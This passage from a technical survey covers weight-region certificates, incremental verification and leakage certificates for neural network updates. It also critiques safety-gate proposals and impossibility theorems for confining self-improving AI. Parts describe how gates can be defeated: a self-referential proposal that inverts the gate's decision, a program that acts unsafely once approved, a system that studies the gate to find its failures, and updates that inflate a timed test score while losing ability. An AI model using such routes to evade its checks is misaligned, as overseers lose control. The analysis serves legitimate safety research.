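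The MNIST network could forget six of the ten digits and still keep all its certificates, because no certificate covered those six. It recognised more than 95% of the 8s and 9s, which it had learned last, and 64% to 78% of the 0s and 1s, which the certificates cover. It got every image of the digits 2 to 7 wrong. Pham and Sun expect that adding certificates for each new task would help, though more certificates also constrain training more.

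### Certifying a region of weights in advance

With Pham and Sun's method, a developer finds out only after retraining whether the certificates have survived. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by computing a locally invariant domain. This is a connected region T of possible weights that contains the current weights and in which every version θ meets the condition

average of φ(θ, x, y) ≤ δ

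The average is over the distribution of inputs x and correct answers y. In the experiments, φ measures error, so δ is the highest acceptable error rate. Once the region is certified, a developer can retrain with any data and any algorithm. If the new weights fall outside the region, a projection step moves them to the nearest point inside it, so the new version needs no further proof. REVEL used the same idea to fit its shields, but recomputed the region after every step.

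A classifier with a single weight w shows how this works. It answers "yes" when wx is greater than 1, and w is currently 2. The old task has four equally likely examples. The correct answer is "no" for x = 0.2 and x = 0.25, and "yes" for x = 1 and x = 2. The specification requires at least 75% accuracy. Every w between 0.5 and 5 meets it, because each weight in that range gets at most one example wrong.

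The method can't certify this whole range, because it bounds each example separately. The classifier gets x = 1 wrong when w is below 1, and x = 0.25 wrong when w is above 4. No weight causes both errors, but the method counts both and certifies an accuracy of only 50%. It can certify the range from 1.1 to 4.9, where x = 0.25 is the only example the classifier can get wrong.

If training on a second task would set w to 6, projection changes it to 4.9. Suppose training then settles at w = 4, and a new search finds that the second task meets its specification for any w from 3 to 7. Both tasks then meet their specifications for w between 3 and 4.9, the intersection of the two regions. Training on a third task must keep w within this range, which is half as wide as the first region. The intersection always contains the current weights as long as the network has learned each task well enough to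 meet its specification. A task that can't be learned that well inside the existing region gets no certificate.

### Intervals over weights and the search for a region

In a real network, the region is usually a box with one interval per weight. Interval bound propagation, as used so far, keeps the weights fixed and varies the input. Here the weights vary as well. Let W and R hold the midpoints and radii of a layer's weights, and m and r those of the values entering it. Leaving out the biases, the layer's outputs have

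midpoints = Wm
radii = |W|r + R|m| + Rr

The first term of each radius comes from the earlier rule, and the other two come from the uncertainty in the weights. For the earlier network wx − 1, with w between 1.2 and 3 and x between 0.9 and 1.1, the midpoint of wx is 2.1 and the radius is 0.21 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 1.2. The lower bound on the output is 2.1 − 1.2 − 1 = −0.1. The true minimum is 0.08, so the rule fails to certify a safe region.

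These errors build up from layer to layer, and a change to an early weight passes through every later layer. The search therefore tends to let the weights in the last layers change the most, and in a deep network the early layers can end up practically frozen.

To find a large region, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work with the expression

size of the region + λ × (δ − certified error)

The search adjusts the ends of the intervals to increase this expression. It raises λ when the certified error exceeds δ, which increases the penalty for violations, and lowers λ when the error is below δ. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Afterwards, the program computes the certificate with the real accuracy.

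The largest region is not always the most useful. On Split-MNIST, a version of MNIST divided into successive tasks, the regions that left the most room for the second task appeared early in the search. Later, the search enlarged the regions mostly by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needed stayed almost fixed. The program therefore saves several regions during the search, and the projection step chooses among them.

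A few examples from the next task help much more. In one test, the network averaged only 20% accuracy on the second task. Without examples from that task, the best choice of weights to fix gave 39%. When the researchers used examples to choose which weights to free, and fixed the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. But a system that learns from whatever it encounters may not have examples of its next task.

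### From a sample to a distribution

The specification concerns a whole distribution, but a developer can test the region only on a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives the safety margin to add to the measured error rate:

margin = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

N is the number of examples, and β is the accepted probability of certifying a region that violates the specification. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee 90% accuracy on the distribution, the region must have a certified accuracy of at least 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 examples, 91.2% is enough.

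The examples must be independent random draws from the distribution and must not be used to choose the region. If the program saves ten regions, as it did for each task on Split-MNIST, and later uses whichever suits the next task, β has to be divided among them. With 1,000 examples, this raises the margin to 5.1 points.

This guarantee covers only average accuracy, so it is weaker than the certificates in earlier sections, which cover every input in a stated set. A guarantee of 90% average accuracy allows the network to fail on one input in ten, and those could be the inputs that matter most. An update may also change which inputs the network gets wrong. If the distribution changes after release, the guarantee no longer applies.

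### Results beside InterContiNet

An earlier paper, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), introduced InterContiNet, which confines learning to certified weight intervals. It trains the network, then shrinks a box around the weights until a chosen share of the network's accuracy is certified. The box for each new task must lie inside the previous one. For example, if the network is 95.3% accurate on the first task and the chosen share is 95%, its accuracy on that task cannot fall below about 90.5%. This limit applies only to the training images and is not corrected for the finite sample.

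Wołczyk and colleagues divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and tested three settings. In the first, the network receives the task identity with each image. In the second, all tasks share the same two labels. In the third, the network chooses among all ten classes. The table gives average accuracy after the last task. Learning without Forgetting trains the network to keep its old outputs on the new data but offers no guarantee, and joint training uses all the data at once.

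| Dataset and setting | InterContiNet | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| MNIST, shared labels | 77.8% | 82.8% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, ten classes | 40.7% | 49.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 72.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, shared labels | 69.5% | 77.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 19.1% | 13.9% | 82.7% |

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran the same three settings on Split-MNIST with a small network of two convolutional layers and one dense layer. When the network was given the task's identity, all methods did well. In the two harder settings, average accuracy fell as tasks were added, but their method stayed competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. InterContiNet's regions often collapsed, leaving the network little room to learn. Their method took 43 seconds to find a region and learn two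 tasks, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

On Split-CIFAR, they trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on the first task and then updated only the classifier on top. When the tasks shared labels, their method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, but the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy the alternatives actually reached. Choosing among all ten classes remained very hard for every method.

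The language experiments used embeddings, lists of numbers that existing language models produce to represent a text. The researchers trained a single linear layer on embeddings from each of five models to detect hate speech in one dataset, then updated it on five other datasets. In a second experiment, they updated an English sentiment classifier on reviews in other languages. In both experiments, the method certified useful minimum accuracies on the original task and often came close to the comparison method's accuracy on the new task.

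That comparison used embeddings from only one model per task, M2-BERT for hate speech and Voyage-3 for sentiment. When a constrained classifier with different embeddings does as well, better embeddings may be offsetting a loss caused by the constraint. The language models never changed, so these results don't show that anyone could certify a useful region for all of a language model's weights. Updating only the last layer also avoids most of the looseness that depth adds to the bounds.

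*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same approach to reinforcement learning. It certifies a region of policy weights against a list of unsafe state-action pairs, then projects every later update into that region.

### How the room to learn shrinks

Intersecting regions can narrow a weight's allowed range but never widen it. If each new task left a weight with 80% of its previous range, ten tasks would leave it with 11% and twenty with about 1%. Wołczyk and colleagues summed the widths of all the intervals and found that the total fell much faster under stricter guarantees, which certified a larger share of accuracy. Even with their strictest setting, some of this total remained after five tasks.

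In a longer test, Wołczyk and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks. InterContiNet could still learn new tasks at the end, about as well as methods that discourage changes to important weights, but another method, Learning without Forgetting, did far better. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a very long sequence of tasks or a very deep network could shrink the region to nothing. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute the collapses in their own tests to loose interval bounds, which make InterContiNet very sensitive to its settings. The learning rates in its published experiments range from 10^−20 to 1,000.

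Part of the lost room for retraining comes from loose bounds rather than real conflict between tasks. In the 2022 tests, certifying only 5% of the first task's accuracy still left actual accuracy above 90%. A tighter verifier could therefore certify larger regions.

Stored examples from old tasks can also give the weights more room to move, because they allow a new search from the current weights. In the one-weight example, a weight that has moved to 1.1 is at the edge of its region. A search from there could instead certify the range from 0.6 to 3.9, where only the example x = 1 can go wrong, so the weight could move lower. In the ten-class setting of Split-MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a large store of old examples and beat a standard method that also replays old data. But their searches drew only 200 examples per task, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 8.7 points. Each new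 search also produces a new proof, so the developer loses part of the advantage of certifying updates in advance.

Another option is to constrain what the network computes instead of its weights. *InTAct* (2025) records the range of each neuron's values on old tasks and limits how much the function can change inside those ranges, while leaving it free to change elsewhere. This may allow more freedom in retraining than constraining the weights, since many different weight settings can compute the same function on the old inputs.

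### Reusing the proof search

Incremental verification doesn't restrict the weights that training can produce, and is meant to make the next proof faster. Ugare and colleagues did this by reusing the old tree of case splits, and got most of their speedups on networks with rounded weights. When they changed every weight at random by up to 2%, their method was still 1.3 to 2 times faster than starting from scratch. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights.

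They also prove that the old tree is certain to work if only the last layer changes and the change is small enough. The size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, must be at most

margin / (size of the specification vector × largest size of the last layer's input)

The margin is the distance between the proved bound and the point at which the specification would fail. If the margin is 0.5, the specification compares two scores (a vector of size √2), and the last layer's input has a size of at most 10, then the limit on changes to that layer's weights is about 0.035. Every change within this limit is safe, so the theorem also certifies a region of weights, in this case a ball.

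*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has ruled out and skips them in related proofs. Reusing these combinations after retraining needs care, because the new weights can make a previously impossible combination possible.

### Statistical certificates for declared changes

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) replaces proof with sampling for large language models. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of prompt the update is meant to affect, for example medical questions. Afterwards, the developer runs the old and new models on the same real prompts and measures how often their decisions differ outside the declared area, a rate the paper calls leakage. Measuring leakage doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The method suits rules such as those of the US Food and Drug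 Administration, which allow some changes that a manufacturer planned in advance.

If the true leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing no change in 149 random prompts would be 0.98^149, or just under 5%. A developer who looks at the results repeatedly and stops when they are good enough needs a stricter test. One such test in the paper certifies a leakage of at most 2% after 172 prompts with no change.

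Ordinary updates failed such tests. On multiple-choice questions, a medical update to Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its answers to other questions. Accuracy on the other questions rose by about one point, so a standard accuracy check would have missed the problem. Usama and Qadir then added a training term that keeps the new model's answer probabilities close to the old model's on unlabelled prompts. Leakage to other questions fell to between 1.4% and 3.3%, depending on the term's strength, but the update lost part of its small gain in medical accuracy. The method also worked on a 72-billion-parameter model.

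As with intersected regions, repeated updates weaken the guarantee because the leakage limits add up. Twenty updates with a limit of 5% each could together change every decision outside the declared areas. In a test with four successive updates to Qwen, the term reduced the total change outside those areas from 19.0% to 4.3%, below the certified limit of 12.0%.

These certificates show only that the new model mostly agrees with the old one, so they preserve its mistakes as well as its good behaviour. They also need outputs that a program can compare reliably. In open-ended chat, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the unmodified model's responses, and no update could be certified.

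## A self-improvement loop that accepts only changes inside a proved ball

A system that keeps modifying its own weights may propose hundreds of changes in a row, and a program called a gate must accept or reject each one. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compares two kinds of gate. One is a classifier trained to tell safe changes from unsafe ones. The other accepts any change that stays inside a ball of weights around a version already found safe, much like the regions that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify before retraining. Scrivens concludes that classifiers cannot keep such a loop safe and that the ball can, but the theorem and experiments support only part of this conclusion.

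### Two conditions for a gate

Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the change proposed at step n if that change is unsafe, and TPR_n the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires that

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite
TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

The first condition keeps the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite, however long the loop runs. A gate that always wrongly accepts one unsafe change in 1,000 fails this condition, because the expected number of errors grows without limit. The condition holds if the error rate at the nth change is 0.01/n², since those rates add up to about 0.016.

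The second condition rules out a gate that stays safe by rejecting almost everything. But it is weak because it counts safe changes rather than improvements. A gate could meet it by accepting an endless series of changes too small to matter.

### The theorem about classifiers

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the error rate falls at least as fast as c/n^p for some p above 1, and that safe and unsafe changes overlap in what the gate observes. The second sum is then finite, so no classifier meets both conditions.

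The proof uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common an observation is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. TPR_n equals the average of this ratio over unsafe changes, with rejected changes counted as zero. Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

TPR_n ≤ C · δ_n^β, where β = 1 − 1/α

Here α is greater than 1, and C is the α-th root of the average of the ratio's α-th power over unsafe changes. The overlap assumption makes C finite for a large enough α.

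With δ_n = 0.01/n² and α = 3, the exponent β is 2/3 and the bound on TPR_n shrinks as 1/n^(4/3). The bounds sum to 0.17 × C over all n, and C is about 2.7 for two normal distributions one standard deviation apart. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average, however long it ran.

The theorem's assumption about the error rate excludes some gates with finite total risk. For example, error rates of 1/(n · (ln n)²), starting at n = 3, have a finite sum but fall more slowly than the theorem requires. For the same two normal distributions, the best classifier can follow this schedule and still accept infinitely many safe changes, though progress would be slow. Scrivens also gives a limit for a fixed number of steps. If the error rates over 500 steps add up to 1, the best classifier can accept at most about 15 of 500 safe proposals.

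The theorem's result depends mainly on the overlap assumption, which implies that unsafe changes can produce any set of observations that safe changes can. A gate that never accepts an unsafe change must then reject practically every safe one too. The proof doesn't depend on how the gate reaches its decision, so it applies to any rule that accepts or rejects changes, including the ball gate. But a proved ball contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, so wherever the ball gate can work, the assumption is false for gates that see all the weights.

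In this framework, safety is a fixed function of the weights, so safe and unsafe networks can overlap only if the gate's input is an incomplete summary of the weights. The earlier network wx − 1 is safe when w is above 10/9. Suppose w starts at 2 and the gate's only input is the distance w has moved. The gate cannot distinguish 3.1, which is safe, from 0.9, which is not, because both are 1.1 away from 2. A gate that takes w itself as input can separate safe from unsafe values perfectly. Scrivens lists perfectly separable changes as an exception to the theorem, but does not mention that this exception covers gates that take every weight as input.

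### What the classifier experiments tested

The main test system is a controller with 12 neurons and 240 weights that steers a simulated robot past three circular obstacles. Each proposal adds random noise to every weight, usually with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 19% of such changes leave a safe controller safe.

None of the 18 classifiers met both conditions. One deep network, which received all 240 weights, classified its 1,000 training examples perfectly but then made 52 false acceptances and 66 true ones. The overlap theorem does not apply to a gate that receives every weight, so a better explanation is that the network failed to learn the boundary from so few examples. Another classifier, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. Most of the others ran at ordinary thresholds with a roughly constant error rate, which violates the first condition however good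 the classifier is.

Another test used artificial data, with safe and unsafe points drawn from overlapping normal distributions in 50 dimensions. Scrivens compares the classifiers on this data with a ball gate, which the paper credits with 500 safe acceptances and no errors. No ball gate could achieve that score here, because every ball contains unsafe points.

### How the ball gate works

The ball gate starts from a controller that is safe on a fixed list of test routes. Its safety margin m is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle on those routes. The Lipschitz constant L is taken over the weights: if the weights move by a distance d, no point on any route moves by more than L × d. This gives

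radius = m / L

In the main run, the radius is 0.3260 / 44.57 = 0.0073. If L is valid, any controller within this radius keeps the robot less than 0.3260 from its old path, so it cannot reach an obstacle. The gate only measures how far the weights have moved, which takes 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating a controller takes 410 milliseconds.

When the weights get close to the edge of the ball, the loop simulates the best controller found so far, measures its margin, finds a new L and starts a new ball around that controller's weights. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. It lets the system move beyond the first ball, but every new ball needs a new safety check.

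In the first test, the gate accepted all 500 proposals and none was unsafe. The proposals were random changes with a standard deviation of 0.00033 per weight, about a thirtieth of the usual size. A typical change moved the weights by 0.0051, well inside the ball, so a gate that accepted everything would have produced the same result. The 500 accepted changes cannot have been applied one after another, because three random steps in a row would typically carry the weights out of the ball.

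Proposals of the usual size typically move the weights by 0.155, which is 21 times the ball's radius. Of 200 such proposals, the ball gate accepted none, while a gate that fully simulated each one accepted 78, all of them safe. The 200 simulations would take 82 seconds at 410 milliseconds each, so the direct check was practical for this controller and allowed much larger steps. The ball becomes useful when direct checks are slow and updates are small.

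### Estimated and analytical radii

The constant 44.57 is an estimate. Scrivens made 300 small changes to the controller, measured how far the robot's path moved relative to the size of each change, and multiplied the largest ratio by a safety factor of 2.5.

Random changes can miss the direction that matters most. Suppose the path responds to only one evenly spread combination of the 240 weights, and its true constant is 100. A random change of length 1 typically moves this combination by 1/√240, or about 0.065, so the measured constant would be about 6.5. The largest of 250 measurements would probably be about 19. Multiplying that by 2.5 gives about 47, less than half the true value. An optimiser that follows gradients is more likely than random sampling to find the sensitive direction.

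To get proofs instead of estimates, Scrivens also computed analytical constants for controllers of seven sizes. The table shows four of them.

| Weights | Radius from estimate | Analytical radius |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

The analytical radius falls about 300-fold from the smallest controller to the largest, while the estimated one falls less than threefold. For the largest controller, the estimated radius is nearly 800 times the analytical one. Either the analytical bound is very loose, or sampling misses the worst directions, or both. If a change is spread evenly over all 17,408 weights, each weight can move by only about 0.00000024 within the analytical radius, which is twice the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1.

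Every controller drawn at random from the balls was safe, which Scrivens reports as 100% soundness. But these tests also sample random directions. If all 200 sampled controllers are safe, up to 1.5% of the ball could still be unsafe at the 95% confidence level.

The formula behind the analytical figures describes how the robot's path responds to small weight changes at the centre of the ball. To cover the whole ball, a proof must also limit how much this response can change with the weights, and the paper's short derivation doesn't do so. A cruder bound for a 240-weight controller gives a constant of 3,227. With the 0.292 margin of the 240-weight controller in the table, this would shrink the radius from 0.0021 to 0.00009.

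### How much the controllers improved

Within a single ball, gradient-guided changes improved the 240-weight controller's performance by 2.95% on average over five runs. The weights moved 0.0383, or 95% of the ball's radius, so the radius was about 0.040. That radius is 19 times the analytical radius in the table for a controller of this size. If improvement is proportional to distance, the analytical radius would allow an improvement of about 0.16% per ball. No experiment measured improvement under the analytical bounds.

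Training through a chain of ten balls, again with estimated constants, raised the controller's performance by 10.4%. In the run Scrivens shows in detail, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius from 0.050 to 0.007. The controller improved partly by steering closer to the obstacles, which meant the next change had to be smaller.

The results were better on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm whose controller has 496 weights. The average reward rose by 4.31 over ten balls, and the margin and radius also grew. But "safe" here means an average reward of at least −20, so a controller that performs better is automatically safer. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which safety and performance conflict.

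Scrivens created such a conflict by adding obstacles to the arm's workspace. The average reward still rose by 3.21, but in the run shown in detail, the reward stopped rising after the sixth ball. The margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001, and the radius roughly halved with each of the last few balls. If that halving continued, all the balls after the tenth would together add only about as much distance as the tenth did, so chaining balls doesn't guarantee unlimited progress.

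In one of the five runs with obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks. A ball with a correct margin and a valid constant cannot contain an unsafe controller, so at least one estimate was probably too low.

Restricting the loop to fewer weights can also allow larger changes to those weights. For a 240-weight controller, the estimated radius was 37 times larger when only 12 weights, the neurons' time constants, could change. However, this restriction removes most of the system's flexibility.

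All these results concern fixed tests. The robot's safety was judged in four-second simulations, using set pairs of start and target positions. A valid ball here would prove safety only on those routes, whereas the stability proofs for controllers described earlier cover every state in a region. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) also proves, with a constructed example, that updates can improve a limited test score while making the system worse overall.

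### Fine-tuning a language model

The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. These matrices contained about 1.26 million weights. Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant by sampling, with a safety factor of 5, and obtained a radius of 1.0 / 90.59 = 0.0110.

Of the 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball and were accepted without a check. The other 42 left it and triggered a safety check with ten adversarial prompts. All 42 passed, and each started a new ball. The weights finished 234 radii from where they began. A ball lasted about two steps early in training and seven near the end, when the updates were smaller. Scrivens estimates that this cut the time spent on checks from about 100 minutes to 21, although the paper also reports a total run time of under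 13 minutes.

The lack of detected violations is weak evidence for the ball, because the prompts tested only the 42 versions outside it. The radius is also hard to interpret, because the margin of 1.0 seems to be the share of prompts that the model handled safely. This share has no Lipschitz constant, since each answer either passes or fails and the share therefore changes in jumps. A margin of 1.0 would also let the share fall to zero before the weights left the ball.

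A second run, with 50 prompts, had worse results. The ball gate accepted 151 of the 200 steps and sent the other 49 to the check, which rejected 20. The final model scored 0.98, apparently 49 prompts out of 50, and Scrivens labels it "not safe". This could not have happened with a sound ball and a loop that undid every rejected step. Scrivens nevertheless takes the run as evidence that the method works with any safety check, because the ball gate accepted a similar share of steps in both runs. That similarity shows that the gate kept reducing the number of checks, but not that the versions it accepted were safe.

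The paper acknowledges that the guarantee for language models depends on estimated Lipschitz constants, and calls computing valid ones at this scale the main open problem. Better ways to confirm that an update stayed inside a ball would not solve it. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) presents a cryptographic proof that an update stays within a size limit, and an outsider can check the proof without seeing the weights. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, producing the proof took about six minutes and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. But the proof only covers how far the weights move, and deriving a limit on behaviour from that still requires a valid Lipschitz constant.

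### Replies and replications

No independent replication or technical reply appears to have been published by early December 2026. A commentary by harryfloyd, *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, repeats the claim that classifiers are the wrong kind of gate but doesn't examine the theorem or the experiments. Replication would take extra work because the public deposit of *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) contains only a PDF, without the scripts the paper lists for each experiment.

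## Theorems and proposals on confining a self-improving system

One way to confine a self-improving system is to keep its weights within a permitted ball. Other approaches limit the kind of model or program it may become. Recent theorems address what such limits can guarantee and the unavoidable tradeoffs in any automatic gate.

### Keeping the reachable models learnable

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when a system that rewrites itself can still learn reliably from limited data. Their answer depends on the system's capacity, which they measure with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that answer "yes" to numbers above some threshold can label a single number either way, but none can answer "yes" to 1 and "no"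 to 2, so this family has a VC dimension of 1. A family with a VC dimension of 10 can fit some sets of ten examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit to ten examples may not be evidence that the system has learned a real pattern.

In the paper's example, a classifier's answer is the sign of a polynomial, and the system may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its own measure of success. Each increase can look like progress on the available data, but without a cap on the degree, the classifier's capacity can grow without limit.

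The theorem covers all the models that the system could reach by following its own rule for self-modification. This combined family counts as learnable if some number of examples is enough to get close to the family's lowest error, with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from. This is possible if and only if the family's VC dimension is finite. Limiting the VC dimension at each step separately is not enough, because a family with just one classifier has a VC dimension of 0, but a system that keeps moving from one such family to another could eventually reach classifiers of every kind.

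This is the classical theorem about VC dimension, applied to the set of models a system can reach. It describes the worst case, so a system with unlimited capacity may still learn its actual task well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than such theorems predict.

To keep capacity bounded, they propose a rule with two gates. The system may accept a change only if

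new measured error ≤ old measured error − (2ε + τ)

and the new models lie inside a family with a VC dimension of at most K, which the developer fixes before looking at the validation data. Here ε limits the gap between measured and true error for every model in the family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by 5 points, for instance from 20% to 15%. The old model's true error is then at least 18% and the new model's is at most 17%, so the change is a real improvement.

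The rule also limits how often the system can improve. A system that starts with a true error of 20% can accept at most 20 changes if each must lower the error by at least one percentage point. For neural networks, the rule could also require a very large validation set, because ε is proportional to √(K/N), where N is the number of validation examples. If K were equal to CNN7's 17 million weights, an ε of 2 percentage points would take roughly 40 billion examples, ignoring constant factors, whereas CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images.

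### Why bounded capacity does not make a model verifiable

Any fixed architecture already has bounded capacity. If it has n weights of 32 bits each, there are at most 2^(32n) possible versions. Labelling d inputs in every possible way takes at least 2^d different classifiers, so the VC dimension is at most 32n. All possible versions of an ACAS Xu network therefore belong to a learnable family, including those that violate the safety specifications and those that a verifier could not prove safe or unsafe in any reasonable time.

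A family of networks can be both easy to verify and unlimited in capacity. One example is the family of networks of every size whose last layer clips the output to between 0 and 1. One short proof shows that none of them outputs more than 1, yet larger networks in the family can fit ever more complicated data.

Bounded capacity guarantees only a limit on the average error on examples from one distribution, so a developer who also wants certificates needs both restrictions.

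### A proposal that does the opposite of what its gate expects

Moser and colleagues examined gates that test whether a proposed program is better than the current one. Such a gate is reliable if it accepts only improvements, and non-conservative if it never rejects one. They proved that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both reliable and non-conservative for all programs, and they checked the proof by computer.

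Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and scores 0 otherwise, and the current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement does the following:

run the gate on this proposal; output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it

The gate is wrong either way, because the proposal is no better if the gate accepts it and is an improvement if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The overlap theorem for classifier gates assumes that safe and unsafe changes look alike, but this impossibility result holds even if the gate reads the whole program.

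Letting the gate make random decisions doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome proposal harder to write, but the proposal still exists. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person.

Both guarantees become possible if the gate checks a limited number of proposals and runs each for at most T steps. The gate can then try them all and pick one with a higher score. The self-referential proposal no longer works, because running the gate takes more than T steps, so any proposal that does so exceeds the time limit and scores 0.

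However, these guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues describe a program that at first solves every task correctly but too slowly to get credit. Each update speeds up the solution to one task enough to get credit and breaks the solution to another. If there are ten tasks, then after five updates the measured score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

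The impossibility theorem does not rule out the proofs in earlier sections. Feed-forward networks perform a fixed number of operations, so complete verifiers still work for them. The theorem matters more for a system that writes and runs its own programs.

### What a restricted class rejects

The theorem does not apply to a gate that accepts only a restricted class of versions, because such a gate may reject good changes. For the earlier network wx − 1, a gate that accepts exactly the values of w between 1.2 and 3 never accepts an unsafe version. But it rejects w = 5, which is also safe and might be more useful. The gate also checks only whether a version meets the specification, so it may accept a safe change that makes the network worse at its task.

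A gate could instead require a proof of improvement with every proposal. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after finding such a proof. Moser and colleagues show that such gates are reliable but reject infinitely many real improvements.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) measured how much a restricted list leaves out. The checker must decide whether a program will ever perform a forbidden action. Running an unsafe program for long enough always reveals the violation, but no method can confirm every safe program. For every sound checker, meaning one that approves only safe programs, there is a safe program of about the same length that it cannot approve. This program searches for a proof that the checker approves it and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. A sound checker never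 approves the program, so the program never finds a proof and never performs the action.

A time limit on the program makes the question decidable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right must work for about as long as the program is allowed to run.

However, the gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list can leave out some safe programs. The Linux kernel uses this approach for extensions in a format called eBPF, accepting only those its verifier can prove safe.

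Very simple lists can leave out many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested one that includes a program only if it contains no forbidden instruction, even in a part that never runs. The list included 71.9% of the safe ones among all possible three-state models of a program, and 47.3% among five-state models.

Better methods determined whether 98.2% of 483,641 short programs were safe. Difficult cases were also rare among 2.2 million random programs, where a 128-step test found every known violation. But a self-improving system doesn't propose changes at random. If it can study the gate, it may be much more likely to find the cases where the gate fails.

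### Does self-modification make lasting safety unprovable?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a system can have a lasting safety certificate only once it has stopped changing what it computes.

He models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for answering any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

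The theorem assumes that the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A restricted class is meant to prevent this. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that permitting only a small set of changes can avoid the theorem, though it limits how much the system can improve itself. For example, the toy network could keep changing forever with w confined to its certified range.

He also concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe after its next update. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and his own example contradicts it. In that example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the update removes its answers for all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can make the prediction for some other update rules, but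 this isn't true of every rule that meets his assumptions.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, draw a different conclusion from Rice's theorem. They propose building systems only from components and operations proven to have the desired property, and requiring every system to finish its computation. Gumbau Mezquita replies that although an algorithm can check one finite machine, no algorithm can check a property for finite machines of every size. This is true, but a system with a fixed limit on its memory has only finitely many possible versions. The remaining obstacle is computing time, because a network with L bits of input has 2^L possible inputs, and checking them one by one quickly becomes infeasible as L grows.

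### Verified compilers as a test case

Compilers offer a practical setting for studying safe self-improvement. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. The main specification, that the translated program must behave as the original does, is clear, and researchers have already proved that some compilers meet it for every program they translate.

When a verified compiler is written in the language it compiles, its proof also covers compiling its own code. It can produce a faster copy of itself, use that copy to produce another, and so on, and by induction one proof covers every round. CakeML can already compile itself with a proof of this kind. CompCert, a better-known verified compiler, cannot, because it compiles C but is written in another language.

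One proposal is to build a verified compiler that also searches large numbers of alternative programs in parallel. This would be closer to how AI developers improve their software, but the specification would still be much clearer than one for a general AI system. The proof allows the compiler to become faster and use less memory while its function stays the same. If someone adds a new ability to the compiler's source code, the new code needs its own proof.

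Even here, a specification can leave out something important. If it lets a mail server list a user's messages in any order, the server could choose an order that reveals something about another user's private mail. Its response time could also leak information. One remedy is to define a menu of precise behaviours, prove that each is safe, and let the system choose one. The menu is another restricted class, and its contents limit how much the system can improve.

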